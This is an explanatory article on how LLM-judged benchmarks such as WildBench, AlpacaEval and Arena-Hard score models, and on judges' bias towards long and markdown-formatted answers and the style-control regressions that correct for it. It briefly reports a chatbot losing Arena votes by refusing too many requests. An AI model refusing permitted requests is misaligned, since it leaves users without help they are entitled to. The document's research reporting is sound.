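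The benchmark rescales each grade as (S − 5) × 2 and averages the results. An 8 becomes 6, a 5 becomes 0 and a 3 becomes −4. The leaderboard evidently multiplies the average by ten, because it lists GPT-4o at 65.3. That score corresponds to an average grade of 8.27, and Gemma 2B's score of 6.2 corresponds to 5.31.

Lin and colleagues chose 5 as the zero point because they consider it borderline acceptable, and they write that the rescaling helps to differentiate models. It turns a gap of about three grade points between GPT-4o and Gemma 2B into 59 points on the leaderboard. But it also multiplies the noise by the same factor and can't change the order of the models, so it doesn't make them easier to tell apart statistically.

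WB-Score and WB-Reward sometimes rank models differently. Claude 3 Opus leads Llama 3 70B by 63.1 to 60.4 on WB-Score but trails it on WB-Reward. Llama 3 8B SimPO and Mistral Large are nearly tied on WB-Score, at 53.9 and 54.2, but SimPO leads by 24.5 points on WB-Reward. Both metrics use the same tasks, checklists and judge, so the difference must come from the form of judging, the baselines or noise. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as SimPO's.

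WB-Score takes about ten minutes and costs about $5 per model, while the paper puts WB-Reward at three to four times that cost, or $15 to $20. *WB-Elo Computation*, a note on a third WildBench metric, instead gives about $15 for each pair of models, so comparing a model with three baselines would cost about $45. Neither source explains the difference.

The third metric, WB-Elo, derives pairwise results from the grades each model has already received. Judging every pair directly would cost far more, since fifty models form 1,225 pairs, which would cost over $18,000 to judge, while grading all fifty once costs $250. A model wins a task if its grade is at least three points higher than its rival's, and any smaller difference counts as a tie. These results then update chess-style ratings. Models already on Chatbot Arena start from their Arena ratings, which partly explains any agreement between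 WB-Elo and the Arena.

### How much the checklists help

WildBench tests the effect of its checklists by removing them from the judge's prompt and comparing WB-Score with Chatbot Arena's ratings. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of the ranks, was 0.905 without checklists and 0.925 with them. But the paper's main table gives 0.940 for the same metric with checklists, and the text doesn't explain the difference. In that table 0.925 is Arena-Hard's correlation, so the number may have been copied by mistake. The two calculations may also have used different models or different runs of the judge.

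The unexplained gap of 0.015 is almost as large as the reported benefit of 0.020. The main table's correlations also rest on only 14 models, so a correlation of 0.925 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.98. The benefit is less uncertain than that range suggests, because both versions of the prompt grade the same models, but Lin and colleagues give no interval for it. Checklists may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much. It also measures agreement with human voters, who can miss errors too, so even a large benefit wouldn't show that checklists make the judge more accurate.

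### Missed requirements and missed errors

A checklist is most useful when the user has set many conditions and an answer ignores some of them. It reminds the judge of each condition, and the judge uses the same list for every model. It helps much less when an answer appears to meet a condition but gets the facts wrong. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), which introduced a leaderboard that includes WildBench, gives an example. A user asked for a table, based on credible sources, comparing the growth of Hungary's and Indonesia's digital economies from 2015 to 2023. One checklist question is whether the answer includes such a table. A table of invented figures would pass unless the judge knew the real ones.

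Some checklist questions do cover correctness. Those for the spreadsheet task include whether the new formula solves the user's problem and has valid syntax. But the checklist doesn't supply a working formula, so the judge still has to work out whether the new one is right. GPT-4 Turbo also helped write the checklists, so if it misinterprets a spreadsheet function, the error could affect both the questions and the verdict.

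ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, points out that WildBench still relies on a model for scoring, even with its checklists. It also cites JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges in which GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing on difficult pairs of answers.

*Xpertbench* replaces the checklist with a stricter rubric, usually with 15 to 40 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrite it, weight each checkpoint from 1 to 10, and have at least one other expert review it. Every checkpoint must cover a single requirement, name the specific content that an answer should contain, and be clearly true or false. WildBench's question about beautiful, poetic prose with an extensive vocabulary would break these rules because it combines several requirements and "beautiful"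 is a matter of taste.

Because the rubric contains part of the correct answer, it can catch errors that a checklist would miss. For the G20 essay, a checkpoint might require the essay to date the first leaders' summit to 2008, so the judge can look for the date without having to know it. This works when experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain. But a good essay on the G20 could leave out that summit, and a rubric that insisted on it would penalise a reasonable choice. To avoid such cases, *Xpertbench* dropped prompts whose success depended on subjective preference, a rule that would exclude many of the requests WildBench was built to cover.

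Even a complete reference answer doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. For Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, the judge has the right answer and only needs to decide whether the model's answer matches it. In human checks, Stanford CRFM found that the original instructions led judges to hallucinate when they read long, incorrect solutions, so it replaced the instructions.

### Who still runs WildBench

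Lin and colleagues' leaderboard is still online and uses version 2 of the tasks, from May 2024, although they had planned regular updates. Stanford AIMS Lab has released individual grades for 71 models on all 1,024 tasks and doesn't consider the benchmark saturated.

The best-documented later use of WildBench is HELM Capabilities, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in March 2025. It combined WildBench with four other tests and initially covered 22 models. It uses 1,000 of WildBench's tasks and only WB-Score, which CRFM chose for simplicity and consistency. In the first version, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded every answer, and the score was the average of their grades.

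WildBench tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, found that the choice barely affected the ranking, and recommended using only one to save money. Stanford CRFM later used three to reduce variance and the effect of any one judge's bias towards models similar to itself. Extra judges also provide a fallback when one returns its grade in a format the software can't read.

HELM also rescales grades differently, as (S − 1)/9, so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. An average grade of 8.27 is 65.3 on WildBench's own leaderboard but 0.81 on HELM's, so readers need to know which scale a published score uses. For example, LLM Stats' *Wild Bench*, which lists eight models, puts Mistral Large 3 first with 0.685. That would be an average grade of about 7.2 on HELM's scale, or about 8.4 if it is a WildBench score divided by 100.

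WildBench's team had arranged for WildChat's maintainers to leave the benchmark's tasks out of the public dataset, so that developers wouldn't train on them by accident. But HELM's leaderboard now shows the full prompts and the models' answers, so anyone collecting training data from the web could pick up the tasks.

According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026. Existing results will stay online, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. Researchers can still run the code on newer models, though the policy warns that parts of it may stop working as companies retire older models. If one of the three judges is retired, new scores will no longer be comparable with the published ones.

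## How far judges favour long and formatted answers

A judge may prefer a long answer to a short one even when it has a checklist or an instruction to value concision. That isn't always a mistake. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the judge prefers a 150-word answer to a 60-word one. There are three possible explanations:

- The longer answer contains more that the user needs, such as a warning that hot water shrinks wool.
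- The extra words add nothing, but readers like a fuller explanation and would have made the same choice.
- The extra words add nothing and readers don't want them, but the judge takes them for content and calls the answer more thorough.

A judge should share readers' preference for long answers if the benchmark is meant to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, but not if it is meant to measure how well an answer completes the task. In either case, the judge makes an error if it mistakes length for content.

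### Why a correlation can't identify length bias

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges on medical questions, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judge's ranking, and 3 places in six-turn conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. It didn't control for content, so the longer answers may have ranked higher because they were better.

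A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench answers. They defined verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for every judge, and they concluded that this bias is much smaller than in 2023. But a judge that overrates length can still show a correlation near zero if the longer answers in a dataset happen to be slightly worse, because the two effects cancel out.

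Length bias is easier to measure when it is known which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, splits the pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A judge that is right 80% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second has a bias of 20 points. This measure improves on a raw correlation, but the two groups may still differ in difficulty, because the better answer may be better by a wider margin when it is also longer.

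Changing an answer's length or format while leaving its content alone avoids these problems.

### Padding that adds nothing

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer padded answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 on 8.7% (2 of 23). The same judges returned a tie when the two answers were identical, so the high failure rates arose with reworded repetition, not exact copies.

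These results are now mainly of historical interest because all three judges are long outdated. The test also used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could have been from about 2% to 27%. The padding was crude enough that a judge could pass by noticing the repetition and still overrate padding that reads well.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used smoother padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, with base versions averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178. The expansion was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 10, and calls 10 ties, its score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

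Another 25 pairs compared a full answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer does contain more information, so a good judge should choose it. The final 50 pairs tested formatting by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headers, bold text and lists. The judges saw these pairs in both orders, and the score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

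| Judge | Padding score | Chose the full answer over the cut one | Markdown score | Raw length correlation in Norman and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

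All five judges could identify incomplete answers, but Llama and the two Gemini models also tended to favour padded answers. With 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's score of −0.12 is only weak evidence that it favours shorter answers.

The last column confirms that a raw correlation reveals little about length bias. Llama has the highest padding score but one of the lowest correlations, while Claude, the only judge that noticeably favours shorter answers, has the highest correlation. The two studies used different answers and instructions, but a good measure of length bias should at least rank Llama above Claude.

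In 16 of Soumik's 50 padding pairs, about a third, the text meant to expand the base answer came out shorter than it. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever text was longer as the long answer. In these pairs, the long answer was therefore the original, and the short one may have lost some of its content. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough to suggest a real bias, but their exact size is uncertain.

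### Formatting

Four of the five judges favoured markdown more strongly than they favoured padding. If ties count as half a win, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that a markdown answer would have a win rate of 88% against the same content in prose. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate would be 55%. Arena-Hard version 2 uses Gemini 2.5 as its official judge, so without style control a model could gain a large advantage by formatting its answers heavily.

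The preference also depends on the subject. On mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to +0.25, and GPT-4o favoured prose, with a score of −0.45. Headers and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow but would look odd in a short story, so some of the preference for markdown may reflect a real advantage for the reader.

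To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the markdown and prose versions of 30 answers, without knowing which would appear first. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it chose prose in only 3% of pairs and picked no winner in most of the others.

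Two readers are too few to establish what people generally prefer, especially when one of them designed the study. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. But the margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points, and the preferences of Claude and both Gemini models fall well outside it, so readability is unlikely to explain the whole effect for those judges.

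### When style and correctness conflict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared how much a model's score falls when its answers are wrong and when their style is unwelcome. They took answers to Arena-Hard version 0.1 from a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training, made the same kind of change to all of them and ran the benchmark again, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the original score, so a 13% loss would reduce a score of 50 to 43.5.

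| Change to every answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Make the wording as repetitive as possible | 8% |
| Make one important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compress the answer as far as possible | 63% |
| Use an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers altered the facts by hand. GPT-4o mini made the other changes, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims.

Brevity lowered the model's score almost five times as much as a factual error did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the error affected only one fact while the compression affected the whole answer. Extreme compression can also remove explanations and worked steps that a user would miss, even if it keeps every claim. Arena-Hard also counts a strong loss three times, so the score falls sharply once the judge starts to rate an answer as much worse. Still, a 13% loss for a factual error is small on a benchmark made up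 mostly of technical problems, where one wrong fact can make an answer useless.

Feuer and colleagues also changed the instructions so that the judge rated each pair on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the Pearson correlation between models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They concluded that judges give most weight to style and completeness.

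These correlations don't prove that style drives the verdict. The same judge gives all the ratings, so it may rate an answer's style more highly because it judged that answer better overall. The conciseness result is harder to explain this way, because the same effect should have raised that rating too. The judges could evidently rate conciseness separately, but it was almost unrelated to their overall preference.

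In another test, the team replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They took this as a sign that the scores depend only modestly on subject knowledge. The result is consistent with a judge that rewards style, but the ranking would also stay the same if the better models were better in every subject.

### Misleading features in the worse answer

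In the padding and markdown tests, the judge chooses between answers of equal quality. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which one answer is better but the other looks more impressive. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and 18 judges. Eleven of the judges are language models that write a verdict, and the other seven are reward models, which only output a score and are mainly used to train other models.

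The team started with pairs in which people had marked the better answer. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one. In the paper's example, the correct answer just states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong one opens by mentioning a detailed examination of the decimal values. For the formatting test, called "beauty" in the paper, the worse answer gained attractive formatting and the better one lost it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each rewritten pair, and the team kept only those where its choice still matched the human one.

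The Bias Sensitivity Rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting, so a lower rate is better. If a judge is right about 200 original pairs but wrong about 30 of them after the rewriting, its rate is 15%.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
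| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% |

Auto-J, a model trained specifically for judging, did worse than GPT-3.5 on all three measures. Among the judges that write out verdicts, general-purpose models were usually more robust than specialised ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that specialised training may teach a judge to rely on superficial features.

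The rate overstates bias in the stronger judges because it counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong, and some verdicts would change simply because the pair was judged again. Over all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2% of the 4,504 pairs. For GPT-3.5, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of almost 22%. The misleading features clearly made GPT-3.5 less accurate, but much of Claude's rate may be noise.

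The checking step may also have hidden some bias. Only 291 of the 500 pairs in the length test passed, compared with 397 in the test of emotional tone. The rewriting may have changed which answer was better in many of the rejected pairs. Length may also have misled the checker, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges that favoured padding in Soumik's test. In that case, the filter would have removed some of the most misleading pairs.

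### Newer judges and reasoning judges

The best judges from 2025 are much less swayed by padding and formatting than GPT-3.5 was, but the benefit of reasoning is less clear. Zhou and colleagues concluded that judges with strong reasoning abilities are less biased, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Their overall rates support this, but only narrowly. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, was almost level with o4-mini overall, far better on length, and the best of the 18 judges on formatting. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, favoured markdown most.

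A stronger model isn't always a less biased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher padding and markdown scores than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The newest models in these controlled tests are from 2025, so the tests don't directly measure bias in the frontier models of late 2026. Norman and colleagues tested models from spring 2026, but their correlations were about as low for GPT-5.4 (0.0018) as for Llama 3.3 70B (0.0011), which favoured padding when Soumik controlled for content. Their results therefore can't show that newer models have stopped favouring padding.

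### Changing the judge's instructions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the usual advice to either tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length or cut every answer to a fixed length before judging. Cutting works poorly for open-ended tasks because it removes content along with padding. All five of Soumik's judges usually detected the missing content in answers cut to 40% of their length, and a user would probably notice it too.

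Telling a judge to ignore length may have little effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested this instruction on four judges that compared pairs of answers to scientific questions, and 97% to 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed more verdicts, between 5% and 16%. The researchers took these results as a sign that their judges were stable. Length may have had little influence on the judges to begin with, or they may have failed to follow the instruction. Repeating the test with padded answers would help to decide between these explanations.

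Telling judges to reason step by step had mixed effects in Soumik's experiments. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But padding scores rose for four of the five judges (GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.26) and stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that analyses an answer point by point may find more to credit in a longer one. The same instruction raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, so a prompt can bring a judge closer to human verdicts without making it less susceptible to padding.

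Soumik also combined step-by-step reasoning, a general rubric and judging each pair in both orders. Claude's agreement with human verdicts rose further, to 69.5%, but its markdown score was 0.73, slightly higher than with no remedy. Llama's padding score rose from 0.44 to 0.56. None of the strategies reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had more success by making the judge collect evidence before choosing. They padded one of two summaries with redundant text and measured how much more often the judges then chose it. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

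| Instructions to the judge | Rise in verdicts for the padded summary |
|---|---|
| Choose the better summary and explain briefly | 4 to 11 points |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose | 9 to 14 points |
| Write notes with quotations on each criterion, score from those notes alone, then choose | 0 to 2 points |

General criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, even though conciseness was one of them. A criterion such as completeness may lead judges to reward extra words. WildBench's checklists cover specific requirements, which might reduce this risk, but none of these experiments tested the checklists with padded answers.

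Collecting evidence first worked partly because it produced more ties. Before any padding was added, judges using this method called a tie 82% to 94% of the time when the summaries were nearly equivalent, while judges with the simplest instructions almost never did. A judge that readily calls ties is hard to mislead but may miss small differences in quality. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tested only summaries, so the method needs further testing before a benchmark such as Arena-Hard relies on it.

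Zhou and colleagues trained the judges themselves on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. This reduced bias and largely preserved the judges' general accuracy. The method is less practical for a benchmark whose judge is a commercial model, because the benchmark's developers usually can't retrain it freely.

### How people compare

People can also favour longer and more attractive answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as language models. Researchers need to compare human and model judgements of the same answers to find out how much more a model favours these features than people do.

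*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, measures how much more often a judge favours the longer answer than human annotators do. The average difference was 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4o mini was 11.3 points above the annotators and Llama 3.3 70B was 9.9 above, while the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini were about 2 points below. A low figure doesn't necessarily indicate a good judge, though. Leaving out three judges whose verdicts had low validity raised the average to 6.5 points.

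The clearest evidence comes from pairs that the annotators called a tie. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The annotators saw no overall difference between these answers, so their own preference for length can't explain the result, though the longer answers might have contained useful details that they overlooked. The annotators' preference for length also varied by language and was strongest in Hindi, where those judging relevance preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time.

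In some settings people show almost no preference for longer answers. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared how language models played characters in social situations, such as two former colleagues meeting after one has built a successful company. The longer answer won in only 51.05% of comparisons.

At least three annotators judged each pair. The guidelines required them to check what each answer inferred about the characters' feelings and intentions, and to penalise invented facts. They also had to justify their choices with specific points from the answers, not vague praise such as "more thorough".

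Wang and colleagues credit the detailed criteria, the required reasons and the short answers, but didn't test them separately. The models had to keep each character's reply to one to three sentences, and the median difference in length between winners and losers was only three tokens, so in many comparisons there was little difference in length for a judge to favour. Detailed guidelines might have much less effect on WildBench's essays, where one answer can be several times as long as another.

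## How style control removes length and formatting from the score

Changing the judge's instructions doesn't reliably stop it from favouring long or formatted answers, so some benchmarks correct the scores afterwards. A regression estimates how much the judge's verdicts depended on differences in length and formatting, and the benchmark removes that effect from each model's score. AlpacaEval applied the method to length, Chatbot Arena extended it to formatting, and Arena-Hard adopted Chatbot Arena's version.

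### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's creators originally left length alone because people who judged the same kind of answers had a similar preference for longer ones. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference much further than human readers would probably have allowed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

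P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(D/s) + ψ · d)

- sigmoid(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability.
- θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline.
- D is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.
- φ is how strongly length affects this model's chances.
- d is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that matters for this model.

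The tanh function limits the effect of large differences in length. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a gap of three counts as 0.995, and no gap can count as more than 1. After fitting the regression, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts. The result can still be read as a win rate, with the baseline at 50%.

To test the correction, the team told each model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Each cell below shows the original win rate, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

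| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its answers were compared with its own. One sentence of instructions could change its original score by 41 points, but its controlled score by only 10. The correction worked even better for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, though, it only narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 15.2 points to 12.1, and for GPT-3.5 the gap grew slightly. Across models, the scores' standard deviation fell from about 25% of their average to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

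The correction also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open ones with extra training on preference data, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that scores longer answers higher. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

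Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length-controlled score. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the resulting model won with answers of normal length and lost with tiny ones, the regression attributed the losses to length. The model's win rate was 3.7% before length control and 25.9% after, even though most of its answers were useless. Limiting how large φ can become reduced the controlled rate to 12.2% and barely affected models that weren't gaming the score, but truncating answers still raised the win rate above 3.7%.

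### Chatbot Arena adds formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds variables to the Arena's Bradley–Terry regression for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

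LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total for both answers:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two differences as equal because both are 20 tokens, although a reader would notice the second much more easily.

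Votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, support this choice. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed more than 127,000 of them using absolute differences in length. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

The regression also rescales each relative difference by its standard deviation, so the coefficients are comparable. In the Arena's 2024 votes, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning. This equals about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale, more than the 26 that separated first place from tenth in November 2026.

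LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor, but the coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. Without length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so lists then get credit for part of the effect of length. The changes in rank also depended on what the regression controlled for:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
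|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction but eight from the formatting correction, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference between two answers, but a model's rank also depends on how far its usual length and formatting are from those of other models.

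The Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. The code is public in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software package for computing the rankings.

### The regression in Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues applied the Arena's method to the verdicts of Arena-Hard's judge. The full model is:

P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

- X identifies the two models. It has one entry per model, which is +1 for the model whose answer comes first, −1 for the one whose answer comes second, and 0 for every other model.
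- β contains one strength per model, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Xβ is therefore the first model's strength minus the second's.
- Z contains the style differences between the two answers, one for each feature.
- γ contains one coefficient per feature, which sets how much a difference in that feature changes the first answer's chances.

The software chooses β and γ together to make the judge's verdicts as probable as possible. The benchmark then drops Zγ and converts each model's β into a win rate against the baseline. It controls for four features:

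- the answer's length in tokens
- the density of markdown headers
- the density of bold text
- the density of lists

Density here means the number of formatting elements per token, whereas Chatbot Arena uses plain counts. Longer answers usually contain more formatting elements, so densities should correlate less with length than counts do and make it easier to estimate the effects of length and formatting separately.

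Suppose a tested model writes 834 tokens and the baseline writes 423. The relative difference in length is (834 − 423)/(834 + 423) = 411/1,257, or 0.327. Assume that the models are equally strong, that their formatting is the same, and that γ for length is 1 before any rescaling, a value chosen for illustration. The longer answer's predicted chance of winning is then sigmoid(0 + 0.327), or 58%. Without the length term, it is sigmoid(0), or 50%, so the regression removes an eight-point advantage that came only from length.

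### Telling models to write more

To test whether this works, Li and colleagues told each of three models to explain things in as much detail as possible, to be chatty, to use as much markdown as possible, or never to use markdown. The table gives each score before and after style control, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
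| None | 78.6 → 75.5 | 44.5 → 41.7 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Detailed | 80.0 → 71.2 | 53.5 → 39.8 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Heavy markdown | 74.5 → 69.3 | 44.9 → 34.9 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No markdown | 61.7 → 62.5 | 37.5 → 39.9 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 68.2 → 61.5 | 44.3 → 39.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking Llama for detail increased its average answer from 606 to 834 tokens and its uncontrolled score by nine points. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the plain version's 41.7. Style control raised GPT-3.5's score by about ten points without any instruction, probably because its answers averaged only 323 tokens, a hundred fewer than the baseline's.

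Length seems to have had a larger effect in practice than in the worked example. If formatting is ignored, the extra correction that each detailed version received implies a γ of roughly 2 to 3 on the same scale. An 834-token answer would then beat an equally good 423-token one 66% to 73% of the time.

The scores in this test are best compared only with each other. The same paper's leaderboard gives Llama 3.1 70B a score of 55.7 without style control, 11 points higher than its score here, and the researchers don't explain why. That difference is larger than the gain from asking for detail.

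Li and colleagues also found that, across the whole leaderboard, style control reduced the Pearson correlation between models' scores and their average answer length from 0.364 to 0.193, and the rank correlation from 0.125 to −0.025. The Pearson correlation with scores from a hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer fell from 0.397 to 0.231. The scores clearly depend less on length with style control, but the ideal correlation may not be zero, because better models might also write longer answers for good reasons.

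### Over-correction or worse answers

After style control, all three detailed versions scored lower than the plain ones, by 4.3 points for Gemini, 1.9 for Llama and 4.3 for GPT-3.5. Arena-Hard's margin of error is usually about two points, so Llama's drop could easily be chance, but all three scores fell. If the additional text had been harmless padding and the correction had been exact, the controlled scores should have stayed the same.

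One explanation is that the detailed answers really were worse. A model that has to explain everything has more chances to make mistakes, and the useful part of its answer may be harder to find. The judge's bias towards length could have hidden their lower quality until style control removed the bias.

The other explanation is that the regression subtracts too much. Suppose a model's answers were always twice as long as the baseline's. The regression couldn't separate the effect of the model's strength from the effect of its length, because either a higher β or a higher γ would account for the same wins. Every comparison in Arena-Hard involves the baseline, so the regression can estimate the effect of length only from prompts where a model's answer is longer or shorter than usual relative to the baseline's.

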